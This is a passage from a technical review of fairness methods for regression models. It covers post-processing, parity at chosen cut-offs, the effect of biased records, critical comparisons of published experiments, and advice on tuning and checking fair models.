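Q is a single increasing function that all groups share, and ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in every group, so parity holds. The developer can therefore drop the parity constraint and fit Q by regressing outcomes on ranks, requiring only that the curve never falls. Unlike the adjustment by Chzhen and colleagues, this step needs recorded outcomes.

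The choice of loss affects how the lost accuracy is divided between groups. Suppose that at some rank f* is 40,000 euros in a group with 20% of the population and 60,000 in the other, and that actual salaries scatter normally around f* with a standard deviation of 5,000. Minimizing squared error gives both groups the weighted average, 56,000. Minimizing absolute error gives them the median of the combined salaries, about 58,400, which is closer to the majority's value and further from the minority's.

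Feng and colleagues also bound the distance between their estimate and the best fair prediction. If Q has two derivatives and the first-stage model is accurate enough, the root mean squared distance shrinks at least as fast as n^(−5/14), so ten times as much data reduces the bound by a factor of 2.3. The theorem assumes that the loss has bounded first and second derivatives, but absolute error has no derivative at zero.

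In a simulation with two equally sized groups, parity reduced accuracy visibly more when the groups' outcomes differed by 5 than when they differed by 1. The simulation used a loss that is less sensitive to outliers than squared error. For squared error, the formula gives minimum increases in MSE of 6.25 and 0.25, respectively, compared with a noise variance of about 94. Parity can thus add little to the MSE even when the groups clearly differ, if outcomes are hard to predict.

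### Parity at a few cut-offs

Charpentier and colleagues reduce the cost by requiring parity only at chosen points. For each cut-off z, they fix the share ℓ of every group whose prediction is at or below it:

P(f(X, A) ≤ z | A = a) = ℓ for every a

They restrict predictions to a grid of K values and prove that the best fair prediction is the grid value y that minimises:

pₐ · (y − f*(x, a))² + λₐ · 1{y ≤ z}

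The last term adds λₐ if y is at or below the cut-off and nothing otherwise. With several cut-offs, each has its own such term. If a person's original prediction is far from the cut-off, it stays the same apart from rounding, because moving it across would reduce accuracy too much. A prediction close to the cut-off may move just across it.

In the worked example, requiring only that half of each group's predictions fall on each side of zero raises the MSE by 0.09 on a fine grid, while full parity raises it by 1.0. The untreated group-aware predictions average 1 in group +1 and −1 in group −1, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in both. To meet the weaker requirement, the model moves the quarter of group +1 with predictions between 0 and 1 down to zero, and the quarter of group −1 with predictions between −1 and 0 to just above zero.

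Most of the disparity remains, however, because the parity gap falls only from 2.0 to 1.74. If someone later moves the cut-off from 0 to 1, the new cut-off will select 50% of group +1 and 9% of group −1, the same as without the correction. Charpentier and colleagues warn that poorly chosen cut-offs can hide disparities elsewhere and recommend reporting results for other cut-offs. Like full post-processing, their method requires knowing group membership at prediction time.

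A coarse grid reduces accuracy, by at most an amount proportional to B²/K if the grid has K values and outcomes lie between −B and B, but a fine grid makes the constraints harder to meet using N people without recorded outcomes. The theorem bounds the expected violation by a constant times √(1/N) + K²/N. Charpentier and colleagues suggest K = N^(1/3), or 20 values for 8,000 people. Their own simulation used 201 values and 4,000 people in total, so K²/N was at least 10. Since no violation can exceed 1, the theorem guarantees little in that case, although the method still brought the groups closer together at the chosen cut-offs.

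### When the recorded outcomes are biased

All of these losses in accuracy are measured against recorded outcomes. If the records are biased, a model that departs from them may be closer to the truth, so part of the measured loss may be illusory. Chzhen and colleagues acknowledge that the market salaries in their example may themselves be discriminatory. Zhao notes Blum and Stangl's proof that a fairness constraint can help recover the most accurate classifier when the training labels are biased.

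For mean parity in a group-aware regression, a short calculation shows when this happens. Suppose bias shifts everyone's recorded outcome in a group by the same amount, and let b be the share of the recorded gap between the groups' averages that is due to bias. Measured against the true outcomes, the cost is:

true cost = (1 − 2b) · measured cost

If the records are accurate (b = 0), all of the measured loss in accuracy from parity is real. If bias explains a quarter of the recorded gap, half of the loss is real. If bias explains half of the gap, parity doesn't reduce accuracy, and if it explains more than half, parity makes predictions more accurate. If the records understate a real gap, b is negative and the true loss is larger than the measured one.

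The two towns described earlier, with recorded crime rates of 10 and 14 but a true rate of 10 in both, are a case where b = 1. An ordinary model predicts 10 and 14, so its average squared error against the true rates is 8. Mean parity removes the false difference between the towns but leaves the overall level too high, predicting 12 for both, so the error falls only to 4. When error is measured against the recorded rates instead, parity appears to raise it from 0 to 4.

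The formula also implies that full parity is the most accurate choice only if the entire gap is false. Otherwise, the most accurate model removes only a share b of the gap. Because b can't be estimated from the records alone, a developer who argues that the loss of accuracy is illusory needs outside evidence, such as a victimisation survey to compare with police records. The argument is also weaker if bias affects only some members of a group, because a uniform shift would then change predictions that were already right.

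## What head-to-head experiments found

Researchers who propose a fair regression method usually test it against a few others, but rarely against methods from all three families. Most also choose to measure the disparity that their own method targets. One comparison below, from *Understanding and Mitigating Accuracy Disparity in Regression* (Chi, Tian and colleagues, 2021), measures accuracy disparity, the difference between two groups' mean squared errors.

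| Study | Reweighting | Penalty or constraint | Adversary | Disparity scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | Difference in correlation between genders |
| Xi and Yu | yes | yes | no | Separation |
| Petrulionyte and colleagues | no | yes | yes | DPVar |
| Grari and colleagues | no | yes | yes | HGR of predictions or residuals |
| Chi and colleagues | group weights only | yes | yes | Accuracy disparity |
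| Zink and Rose | no | yes | no | Average residuals |

### All three families on one task

Han and colleagues predicted valence, a score from 1 to 9 for how positive a Facebook post is. A language model turned each of the 2,883 posts into a list of numbers, and a small neural network predicted the score from that list. The sensitive attribute was the author's gender. They measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and actual scores, in percent, and fairness as 100 minus the difference between that correlation for men and for women. They used five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set.

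| Method | Accuracy | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 63.4 ± 2.5 | 85.2 ± 0.4 |
| Reweighting | 63.7 ± 1.5 | 84.7 ± 0.9 |
| Resampling adjusted during training | 68.3 ± 1.5 | 85.2 ± 0.6 |
| Penalty on loss gaps within outcome bins | 65.9 ± 0.9 | 85.1 ± 0.4 |
| Penalty on loss gaps overall | 65.4 ± 1.3 | 85.0 ± 0.4 |
| Adversary | 69.4 ± 0.4 | 85.8 ± 0.3 |
| Linear projection | 70.5 ± 0.0 | 88.5 ± 0.0 |

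Only the linear projection result supports Han and colleagues' conclusion that existing methods can substantially improve fairness in regression. Linear projection belongs to none of the three families. It removes from each post's numerical representation the directions that linear models can use to predict gender. Reweighting, the penalties and the adversary changed the fairness score by between −0.5 and +0.6 points. With about 1,440 posts per gender, a difference between two correlations near 0.65 has a standard error of about 2 points. Testing every method on the same posts cancels some of that noise, but changes of half a point are still weak evidence of a real effect.

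The spread after the ± sign probably understates the uncertainty. It is exactly zero for the linear projection, which couldn't happen if it included variation between the five folds.

The methods differ much more in accuracy, and several beat the untreated network by 5 points or more. The untreated network probably overfitted, so any method that restricted it could help. Han and colleagues suggest that the projection did best because a linear method suits such a small data set. Tuning may also have helped some methods, because the researchers tried 60 settings for the adversary and 40 for each loss-gap penalty and kept the best. The untreated and reweighted models had no extra setting to tune.

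Han and colleagues rank the methods by combining the accuracy and fairness scores into a distance from a perfect 100 on both. Adversarial debiasing reduces this distance from 39.5 to 33.7, but about 95% of the improvement comes from accuracy. If the fairness score had stayed at the untreated model's level, the distance would still have fallen to 34.0.

The fairness score also matches none of the five criteria defined at the start. If a model rated every woman's post one point too low, the correlation within each gender would stay the same, so the score would not reflect the error. The adversary targeted parity and may have made average predictions more equal across genders, but the study doesn't report those averages.

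On a second task, predicting arousal (how calm or excited a post is), the linear projection looked either the least fair or the most fair of the methods, depending on the measure. It had the widest correlation gap, 0.09 compared with 0.06 for the untreated network, but the narrowest gap in mean absolute error, 0.03 compared with 0.08.

### Reweighting against penalties

Xi and Yu compared FairReweighing to three methods that act during training: the pairwise penalty of Berk and colleagues, the parity method of Agarwal and colleagues, and a 2020 method by Narasimhan and colleagues that equalises how often a model correctly ranks pairs of people from different groups. Every method used linear regression, and the results are averages over 20 random splits of the data into equal halves for training and testing. Lower is better for Î_sep and Ĉ_sep, the separation measures described earlier.

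| Method | Law School: MSE | Law School: Î_sep | Crime, race as yes/no: MSE | Crime, race as yes/no: Î_sep | Crime, race as percentage: MSE | Crime, race as percentage: Ĉ_sep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.073 | 0.056 | 0.020 | 0.191 | 0.020 | 0.205 |
| Berk and colleagues | 0.075 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.043 | 0.024 | 0.055 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 0.075 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.046 | 0.024 | 0.048 |
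| Narasimhan and colleagues | 0.073 | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.065 | 0.029 | 0.077 |
| FairReweighing, neighbour version | 0.074 | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.024 | 0.011 |
| FairReweighing, kernel version | 0.079 | 0.017 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.025 | 0.013 |

The crime data with race as a yes/no variable allow the cleanest comparison, because most methods had nearly the same MSE. At that accuracy, FairReweighing left about half as much dependence on race as the methods of Berk et al. and Agarwal et al.

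On the law school data, the differences in accuracy are too small to interpret. The neighbour version has a higher MSE than the untreated model but also a higher R², the share of variance explained (0.543 against 0.526). This is very unlikely if both models were tested on the same students, so differences of this size probably reflect the random splits.

FairReweighing's lead looks largest when race is a percentage, where its Ĉ_sep is less than a quarter of any other method's. But Xi and Yu apparently trained each of the other methods once, on the yes/no variable, and then scored it on the percentage, since those methods' MSE and R² are identical to three decimals in the two versions of the crime task. They gave FairReweighing the percentage itself. FairReweighing also lost more accuracy here, with an R² of 0.532 or 0.538 compared with 0.553 for Berk and colleagues' penalty.

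Xi and Yu measured only one disparity, separation, and acknowledge that none of the competing methods was designed for it. They also tuned FairReweighing on Ĉ_sep but report each competing method at a single setting. A different weight could change a method's result considerably. In the worked example, a light mean penalty achieved separation almost as accurately as reweighting, while a heavy one overshot it. The study also omits the obvious comparison, an adversary that receives the true outcome.

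### Penalties against an adversary

Petrulionyte and colleagues compared their two versions of a DPVar penalty, FBO and ITD, with adversarial debiasing and three other penalties. The first of these three penalties limits the variance that a linear regression on the attribute A explains, the second is linear HSIC, and the third is a version of GDP that first compresses A to two dimensions. They ran three experiments and scored each by MSE and DPVar.

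The first experiment used the simulated problem described earlier, in which A affects the average of one input but only the spread of the other. Each method was trained with 17 penalty weights on ten simulated data sets. FBO came close to the best possible trade-off for a linear model over almost the whole range. ITD moved in the same direction but covered less of the range with the same number of training steps. None of the other methods followed the best possible trade-off curve.

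The simulation's design makes most of these failures unavoidable. The disparity has zero correlation with A, so the two linear penalties can't detect it. The GDP variant fails because it compresses the attribute, which consists of three numbers built from three hidden variables, to its two directions of greatest variance. The disparity depends only on the hidden variable that accounts for the third direction (variance 0.22, compared with 1.78 and 1 for the others), so the compression discards that variable. The experiment therefore tests this shortcut and not GDP itself, which would have needed a grid of only 5,832 points for three attributes.

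Adversarial debiasing probably has the opposite problem. An adversary can learn about A from the input whose spread varies with A, so training discourages the model from using that input. Mean parity allows the model to use it, and dropping it reduces accuracy far more than dropping the other input does.

The second experiment used 21 public data sets, each with 11 random seeds. From a list of 105 numerical regression tasks, Petrulionyte and colleagues kept those with at least 5,000 usable rows and a real conflict between accuracy and mean parity. The data sets had no natural sensitive attributes, so the researchers used 3 to 20 columns that correlated with both the outcome and the remaining inputs as sensitive attributes. They set tight, medium and loose limits on DPVar. For each limit, the winner was the method with the lowest test MSE among those that had met the limit on separate validation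 data.

ITD won most often at all three limits. FBO came second at the tight and loose limits, but the GDP variant narrowly beat it for second place at the medium limit. The adversarial method never finished in the top two. FBO and ITD achieved these results even though they learned to predict the outcome from only half of the training data.

Counting wins doesn't show how large each win was. FBO and ITD were also the only methods built to reduce DPVar directly. The HSIC model was linear, while the others were neural networks, so it could lose on data with curved relationships for reasons unrelated to its penalty. The cap of 90 configurations per neural method made tuning fair, but each configuration trained for only 300 steps. That may be too few for adversarial training, in which two models have to adapt to each other.

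The third experiment used Communities and Crime, with ten sensitive attributes covering race, age, foreign birth and English proficiency. Over most of the range, FBO, ITD and linear HSIC had the lowest MSE for a given DPVar. HSIC took 0.58 seconds for its entire search, compared with 9.4 for FBO and 111 for the GDP variant. The linear R² penalty reached the lowest DPVar of all, but it reduced accuracy much more.

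Petrulionyte and colleagues also compared FBO and ITD with the GDP variant on a combined score, MSE + w · DPVar, using five random splits. Negative numbers favour FBO or ITD:

| Weight w on DPVar | ITD minus GDP variant | FBO minus GDP variant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.011 | +0.010 |
| 0.5 | −0.023 | −0.036 |
| 2 | −0.124 | −0.143 |
| 10 | +0.641 | −0.025 |

When only accuracy counted (w = 0), FBO and ITD did slightly worse, probably because they learned from half as many communities. At w = 2, both beat the GDP variant in all five splits. FBO's advantage came from both a lower MSE (by 0.020, or 2% of the outcome's variance) and a lower DPVar (by 0.062). At w = 10, ITD did much worse, although it had performed best in the larger benchmark. Its selected penalty was the heaviest available in every split, so a still heavier one might have improved its results.

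The five splits all come from the same 1,994 communities, so they aren't independent. Even if they were, five wins out of five would give a p-value of 0.0625. Petrulionyte and colleagues don't claim statistical significance.

### Removing all dependence

Grari and colleagues compared three adversaries with the kernel penalty of Mary and colleagues. The adversaries estimate HGR, χ² and mutual information. The researchers used three data sets with continuous attributes:

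- **Census:** the child poverty rate in about 74,000 American neighbourhoods, with the percentage of women as the sensitive attribute.
- **Motor insurance:** the average cost of third-party claims for 36,311 French policies, with the driver's age as the attribute.
- **Communities and Crime:** the violent crime rate, with one ethnic group's share of the population as the attribute.

They adjusted each method's penalty weight so that the methods had similar MSEs, and averaged the results over five random splits. The table leaves out the χ² and mutual-information adversaries, whose results were mostly close to the others:

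| Data and method | Parity: MSE | Parity: HGR | Equalised residuals: MSE | Equalised residuals: HGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, untreated | 0.274 | 0.212 | 0.274 | 0.157 |
| Census, HGR adversary | 0.526 | 0.057 | 0.334 | 0.068 |
| Census, kernel penalty | 0.541 | 0.075 | 0.408 | 0.092 |
| Motor, untreated | 0.945 | 0.201 | 0.945 | 0.145 |
| Motor, HGR adversary | 0.971 | 0.072 | 0.991 | 0.102 |
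| Motor, kernel penalty | 0.979 | 0.077 | 1.019 | 0.111 |
| Crime, untreated | 0.384 | 0.732 | 0.385 | 0.472 |
| Crime, HGR adversary | 0.781 | 0.356 | 0.583 | 0.382 |
| Crime, kernel penalty | 0.778 | 0.371 | 0.579 | 0.381 |

Enforcing parity with the HGR adversary raised the MSE by 3% on the motor data, 92% on the census data and 103% on the crime data. The loss on the motor data is more serious than the 3% suggests. The MSEs suggest that the researchers scaled each outcome to have a variance of 1, in which case predicting the average for everyone would give an MSE of about 1. If so, the untreated motor model explains only 5.5% of the variance in claim costs, and the fair model 2.9%. Parity then removed about 47% of the explained variance on the motor data, 35% on the census data and 64% on the crime data. The kernel penalty's motor model for equalised residuals, with an MSE of 1.019, would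 be less accurate than a flat premium.

The four methods differ little on parity when their accuracy is similar. Their HGR ranges from 0.057 to 0.075 on the census data, from 0.072 to 0.078 on the motor data and from 0.356 to 0.395 on the crime data. The HGR adversary has the lowest value on all three datasets, but it is trained to reduce HGR, and the paper doesn't report the spread across the five splits.

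Adversarial debiasing most clearly outperformed a penalty on the census data under equalised residuals. It raised the MSE by 22%, while the kernel penalty raised it by 49% and left more dependence. The two methods were practically tied on the crime data.

Fairness is hard to measure on the crime data, where the test set has only about 400 communities. Three ways of estimating HGR gave 0.36, 0.17 and 0.10 for the same adversarially trained model. Grari and colleagues therefore added a simpler metric. It splits the test data into 50 equal groups by attribute value and averages the distance between each group's mean prediction and the overall mean. They consider it the most reliable of their metrics.

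On the crime data, though, each of the 50 groups would contain only eight communities. Even if predictions were unrelated to race, chance would make the group means differ from the overall mean by about 0.13, assuming the predictions varied as much as an MSE of 0.78 normally implies. The χ² and mutual-information adversaries scored 0.12 and 0.14, so they can't be distinguished from perfect parity on this metric. The HGR adversary scored 0.04, which is lower than chance should allow, though the groups may have been larger than described. Either way, the metric isn't solid evidence that the HGR adversary was fairer on this data set.

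### Equal errors in both groups

Chi and colleagues wanted a model to be equally accurate for two groups. This goal resembles bounded group loss, but a model can also meet it by making larger errors for the group it serves better. They prove an upper bound on the accuracy disparity that has two terms. The first grows with the difference between the groups' outcome distributions, which no model can change. The second grows with the difference between the groups' average predictions for people with the same outcome. To reduce the second term, they used adversaries that receive the true outcome along with a network's hidden layer. One adversary classifies people by group, and the other estimates a Wasserstein distance.

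The researchers compared these adversaries with bounded group loss and with the R² limit of Komiyama and colleagues on five data sets, using ten random seeds. Three of the data sets have numerical outcomes: crime rates, law students' undergraduate grades and medical charges. The other two have yes/no outcomes that the researchers treated as numbers.

The adversaries gave the best trade-offs on four of the five data sets. On the law school data, they reduced the disparity only with a large loss of accuracy. The Wasserstein adversary was more reliable than the classifying adversary, which failed to reduce the disparity on the crime, medical and Adult data and sometimes lowered accuracy as well. Chi and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Results for both adversaries varied more between seeds as the fairness weight rose.

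Two problems weaken the comparison with the R² limit. Even with the limit switched off by setting it to 1, the model explained only 36% of the variance in crime rates and 27% in medical charges, while the bounded group loss models explained 54% and 69% under their loosest ceilings. The R² method therefore performed worse mainly because its underlying model was worse. Its published results for the law school data also match the crime results almost digit for digit, which looks like a copying error.

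For the medical experiment, Chi and colleagues kept only 33 men and 331 women to create a small, unbalanced data set, and used 30% of the records for testing. The measured disparity therefore depends on the errors for about ten men.

Bounded group loss on the crime data shows why a smaller disparity isn't always an improvement. Tightening the ceiling reduced the disparity from 0.024 to 0.019 but also cut the variance explained from 54% to 39%. On this data set's scale, that raises the overall MSE from about 0.025 to 0.033. The overall error rose by more than the disparity shrank, so the error must have risen in both groups. The ceiling was 0.01, well below what the model could achieve.

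### Health spending

Zink and Rose compared penalties and constraints as ways to reduce underpayments to insurers. They predicted the 2016 spending of 100,000 privately insured Americans from their age, sex and 2015 diagnoses. They focused on the 13.8% with mental health or substance use disorders, who cost $11,520 on average, compared with $5,880 for everyone else. All results come from five-fold cross-validation, and negative amounts mean the formula pays too little.

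| Method | R² | Average error, group | Average error, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 12.9% | −$1,872 | +$293 |
| Penalty on the squared gap in average residuals | 12.8% | −$1,208 | +$188 |
| Partial constraint on the group's average | 12.6% | −$411 | +$62 |
| Penalty on the group's underpayment, not squared | 12.5% | −$232 | +$34 |
| Full constraint on the group's average | 12.4% | −$46 | +$4 |
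| Constraint on the covariance of residuals and group | 12.4% | −$46 | +$4 |

Removing 98% of the underpayment reduced R² by only half a percentage point. This is the most encouraging result in these studies, and it comes from a large sample and a real policy problem.

The table's ranking of methods, though, mostly reflects how strongly Zink and Rose applied each one. With a squared penalty, the remaining gap is gap(0)/(1 + λq), as given earlier. Their largest penalty weight, 30,000, reduced the gap in average residuals from 2,165 dollars to 1,396. Given these two figures, the formula gives a weight of about 2.3 million to reduce the gap to 50 dollars, as the full constraint did.

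The covariance constraint gave the same result whether it was meant to allow 20% or 80% of the original covariance. The formula as printed compares a sum over all 100,000 people to a limit calculated for an average, so the limit is practically zero at every setting. That would also explain why this method tied with the full constraint.

The unsquared penalty has a different risk, which is overpayment. A squared penalty falls to zero when the gap closes, but an unsquared one keeps falling as payments rise past that point. In a linear model, the payment rises in proportion to the weight. A weight of 10,000 raised the group's average payment by 1,640 dollars, so a weight of 30,000 should turn the underpayment into an overpayment of about 3,000 dollars. Zink and Rose did find large overpayments at that weight, and R² fell to 9%.

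The full constraint also did badly in their simulations. In one, with samples of 1,000 people, it reduced the average underpayment from 43 to 1 but cut R² from 56% to −34%, which is worse than predicting the average for everyone. Membership of the simulated group depended mainly on having two characteristics at once. The formula had no term for that combination, so it could raise the group's predictions only by raising them for many other people too. The constraint reduces accuracy little when the inputs identify the group well.

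In the real data, the formula's diagnosis categories identified mental health or substance use disorders in only 2.6% of people, about a fifth of the group. If the whole correction came through those categories, each person in them would need about $9,900 more to raise the group's average by $1,872. Other diagnoses probably accounted for part of the correction, but the coefficient for schizophrenia did rise by 180%. Even with the group's average correct, insurers could then have a reason to attract the people whose diagnoses the formula counts and avoid the rest of the group.

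### The same data under different names

The most recent comparisons mainly concern post-processing. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) tests methods based on optimal transport, the mathematics behind the barycentre formula, against an earlier method called FairReg. On the crime data, a simple version that used a noisy proxy for the sensitive attribute did worse than FairReg throughout. Le Nhat and colleagues tested their criterion for the upper tail on the law school and crime data and on California house prices. For the house prices, the sensitive attribute was whether a house was in the north or south of the state, which reflects the shortage of suitable public data sets.

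Even results on the same data set are often not comparable, because researchers define the task differently. Four studies used data under the name Law School:

| Study | Students | Outcome | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and Yu | 22,407 | First-year grades | Black and white |
| Le Nhat and colleagues | 22,342 | Grades | 92% white, 8% non-white |
| *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* | 20,649 | First-year grades | 85% white, 15% non-white |
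| Chi and colleagues | 1,823 | Undergraduate grades | Women and men |

Models trained on the smallest version of the dataset, which Zhao also used, have little accuracy to lose. The bounded group loss models that Chi and colleagues trained on it explained only 14% of the variance in grades, so predicting the average for every student would raise the MSE by 16%. This adds to the doubt about Zhao's finding that parity barely reduced accuracy.

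### Where the results agree

The choice of criterion seems to affect accuracy more than the choice of method. Communities and Crime allows a rough comparison across studies, because the untreated models in Xi and Yu and in Grari and colleagues explain almost the same share of the variance (63% and 62%). Judging by R², improving separation for a yes/no attribute raised the MSE by 16% to 21% with FairReweighing and the methods of Berk and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues. Equalising residuals raised it by about 50%, and pursuing parity raised it by just over 100%. These increases don't correspond to equal amounts of fairness, since the studies used different attributes and measures, and Grari and colleagues' models still left considerable dependence. But the difference between separation and parity is large, and it is consistent with the results of the group-aware models in the worked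 example.

Simple linear methods also perform well on small data sets. A linear projection did best on the Facebook posts, and linear HSIC matched the neural DPVar penalties on the crime data in much less computing time. Both data sets have fewer than 3,000 rows, so these results don't show that linear methods would do as well on an insurer's full portfolio.

Adversarial debiasing did well in experiments by Grari and colleagues and by Chi and colleagues but poorly in those by Petrulionyte and colleagues. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from scoring fairness differently. An adversary that removes all dependence does well when the score is HGR, but when the score is DPVar, it loses accuracy by removing differences in spread that DPVar doesn't measure. Similarly, FairReweighing did best in a comparison scored on separation, against methods built for other criteria.

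Reweighting and adversarial debiasing are the hardest to rank against each other. Only Han and colleagues tested the standard version of both on a regression task. They used a fairness score that neither method targets, and neither changed it by more than the noise. None of these studies compared FairReweighing with an adversary that receives the true outcome, although both aim at separation and the crime data would allow a direct test.

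## Tuning a method and checking the result

Some of these comparisons are hard to interpret because the researchers tuned one method more thoroughly than its rivals. A developer choosing a method for a real model can make the same mistake. They can also pick a model that looks fair on the data they used to choose it but treats new customers unequally.

### The order of work

The benchmark by Petrulionyte and colleagues is a good template. For a developer with one model to build, the steps are:

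1. Split the data. The benchmark used two-thirds for training and a sixth each for validation and testing. Calculate scaling factors, bins and example weights from the training data alone.
2. Choose a disparity measure and set its highest acceptable value, the disparity budget.
3. Train an ordinary model and every candidate method, trying the same number of settings for each method.
4. Measure every model's disparity on the validation data in the same way. Discard the models over the budget and choose the one with the lowest error among the rest.
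5. Measure the chosen model's error and disparity once on the test data.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with other random seeds, and with other splits if data are scarce. Make every choice before looking at any test result.

Petrulionyte and colleagues set their budgets at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way from the lowest to the highest DPVar that any method reached on the validation data. That works for comparing methods, but one method with extreme results would move all three budgets. A developer should instead base the budget on the harm a disparity would cause, for example by limiting the parity gap to 20 euros a year.

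The validation data must also include enough people from each group to measure a gap that small. If premiums have a standard deviation of 200 euros in each group, a validation set of 1,000 men and 1,000 women measures the parity gap with a standard error of about 9 euros. With 1,900 people in one group and 100 in the other, the standard error is about 20 euros, as large as the budget.

The more settings a developer tries, the more likely it is that some model will meet the budget by luck. Suppose 20 models all have a true gap of 30 euros, and each gap is measured with a standard error of 9 euros. If the measurement errors were independent, there would be a 94% chance that at least one model appeared to be within a budget of 20 euros. The real chance is lower because the models share the same validation data. To be 95% confident that a single model is within the budget, the developer would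 need a measured gap of about 5 euros or less.

Equal tuning means giving each method a similar number of attempts over a wide enough range. In the benchmark, each neural method could use up to 11 positive penalty weights, with eight combinations of its other settings per weight, plus two models without a penalty. The search began with weights from 0.5 to 5,000 and added more where the validation results suggested it. If the best model uses the largest weight tested, as ITD's did on the crime data, the developer should extend the range.

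Sometimes no model in the search meets the budget. For parity, this always means the search stopped too early, because a constant prediction has no gap.

Because repeated splits of one data set overlap, Petrulionyte and colleagues also resampled the crime data by state, keeping all communities from the same state together. With a weight of 2 on DPVar, the 95% interval for FBO's advantage over the GDP variant on the combined score was 0.110 to 0.181, but with a weight of 10 the interval included zero. These intervals don't include variation from retraining the models. An insurer could resample households or towns in the same way.

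### Evidence on tuning from classification

The main studies of tuning and stability concern classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about regression.

*Different Horses for Different Courses* (Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested five penalties and two adversarial methods, but no reweighting. An earlier benchmark, FFB, had used one combination of training settings per data set and found that an HSIC penalty gave the best trade-off. Ganesh and colleagues varied the batch size, learning rate and network size, in seven combinations per data set. On the Adult data, two other penalties matched or beat HSIC under some of these combinations. With large batches and a high learning rate, most methods that had done well failed to converge, while the two adversarial methods achieved good fairness scores.

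When only the best models from each method were compared, several methods were competitive on almost every data set, and all seven were competitive on the smallest, a set of 1,000 German credit records. But this comparison favours methods whose results vary widely, because it picks the best runs across seeds as well as settings, and those methods are more likely to produce a good result by chance.

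Ganesh and colleagues also measured ambiguity, the share of people whose predicted class changes between similarly accurate models trained with the same method. On Adult, it was 17% for ordinary training, 30% for a direct penalty on the parity gap and 47% for adversarial debiasing. Adversarial debiasing had the highest ambiguity in six of ten tasks. It took about as long as ordinary training, whereas HSIC took about 50% longer on the census data.

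For a regression model, the equivalent check is to measure how much one person's prediction changes between seeds. An insurer can reduce this variation by averaging several models. The averaged model's mean parity gap is the average of the individual gaps, so averaging preserves mean parity. It doesn't always preserve full demographic parity, because two models' predictions can each be independent of A while their average is not.

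*A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Software Fairness* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) made a broader comparison of 17 methods on eight classification tasks. The methods included reweighting, a penalty and an adversary, although several were variants of the same method. Fairness improved in about half of the cases, and performance fell significantly in 42% to 75%, depending on the accuracy measure. The best method beat the others in 29% of cases. Some of these failures are unsurprising, because the researchers scored every method on four fairness measures, including ones it didn't target. The results still support training an ordinary model alongside the candidates, since a fairness method may not improve anything.

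A more recent test shows how badly adversarial training can go. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, trained classifiers on Adult with gender as the sensitive attribute. The table gives averages in percent or percentage points, with standard deviations across runs:

| Model | Accuracy | Parity gap | Gap among actual high earners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 85.63 ± 0.34 | 16.52 ± 0.91 | 8.43 ± 3.20 |
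| Direct penalty on the parity gap | 82.42 ± 0.39 | 1.29 ± 0.95 | 20.15 ± 1.13 |
| Adversary | 81.58 ± 1.26 | 16.3 ± 7.5 | 14.2 ± 8.6 |

The adversary reduced accuracy by four points and on average left the parity gap unchanged. The standard deviation was large, so some runs probably narrowed the gap considerably while others widened it. This looks like a failure of training rather than a limit of the method, because Zhang and colleagues had narrowed a gap on the same data with an adversary, although they targeted separation rather than parity.

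Unequal tuning may have contributed to the differences between methods. Liu and colleagues tried ten weights for the adversary, from 0.5 to 3.5, and 15 for their new penalty, the largest 150 million times the smallest. But the range for the direct penalty was nearly as narrow as the adversary's, so the range of weights alone can't explain the difference between the direct penalty and the adversary.

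The direct penalty more than doubled the gap among actual high earners. The paper reports only the size of this gap, but the gap may have reversed direction, as the same-outcome gap did under full parity in the worked example.

### How each family fails

| Family | Settings that matter most | Typical failure | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Weight, batch size, kernel bandwidth | Predictions shrink towards a constant | Their spread falls within every group |
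| Penalty | Choice of measure | The measure reaches zero but the criterion isn't met | A different measure still finds a disparity |
| Reweighting | Bandwidth or number of bins, cap on the weights | A few examples dominate | Small effective sample size |
| Reweighting | Number of attributes and bins | Some combinations are empty | Outcome and attribute stay related in the weighted data |
| Adversary | Its size, loss, learning rate and number of updates | It is too weak to find the disparity | A fresh adversary predicts A better |
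| Adversary | Fairness weight and learning rates | Training oscillates or collapses | Results change sharply between checkpoints or seeds |

**Penalties.** The spread of predictions within each group is a better sign of collapse than the overall spread, because the overall spread should fall as the groups' averages move closer. In the worked example, the full mean penalty reduces the overall standard deviation of the group-aware model's predictions from 1.80 to 1.50, but the standard deviation within each group stays at 1.50. The group-blind linear model's predictions shrink to a constant.

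Small batches can cause a collapse even when there is no disparity to remove. If a batch contains n₁ and n₀ people from the two groups and predictions have a variance of s² within each group, the squared parity gap in the batch is on average:

average squared gap in a batch = (true gap)² + s² · (1/n₁ + 1/n₀)

The second term is noise, but the model can lower it by reducing s². Suppose the true gap is zero, every batch has 16 people from each group and the penalty weight is 10. The best model then shrinks its predictions to 44% of their proper spread. With 512 people from each group, it shrinks them only to 96%. Random batches can also miss a small group entirely. If a group makes up 5% of the data, about 19% of batches of 32 contain none of its members. Ganesh and colleagues suspect that small batches also explain why HSIC did poorly on the two smallest data sets.

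Kernel bandwidth can have an equally strong effect. When Liu and colleagues set it to 1, the parity gap was only 3.4 points, but accuracy fell to 24.8%. They call this a nearly random classifier. Since 24.8% is also the share of high earners in Adult, the model was probably classifying almost everyone as a high earner. At their recommended bandwidth of 10, accuracy was 85.5%, but the gap was 20.3 points, wider than the untreated model's.

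A model can also violate the fairness criterion while scoring well on the measure its penalty uses. For example, linear HSIC is zero for the insurer with U-shaped premiums. The developer should therefore score models on validation data with a measure that detects disparities the penalty misses, such as DPVar for a linear penalty or the KS distance for a mean penalty.

Before training on reweighted data, the developer should calculate the effective sample size and the share of the total weight held by the 1% of examples with the largest weights. The developer can also retrain the model without that 1%. If the parity gap or the coefficients change much, the result depends on a few unusual people, and the developer should cap the weights or widen the bandwidth.

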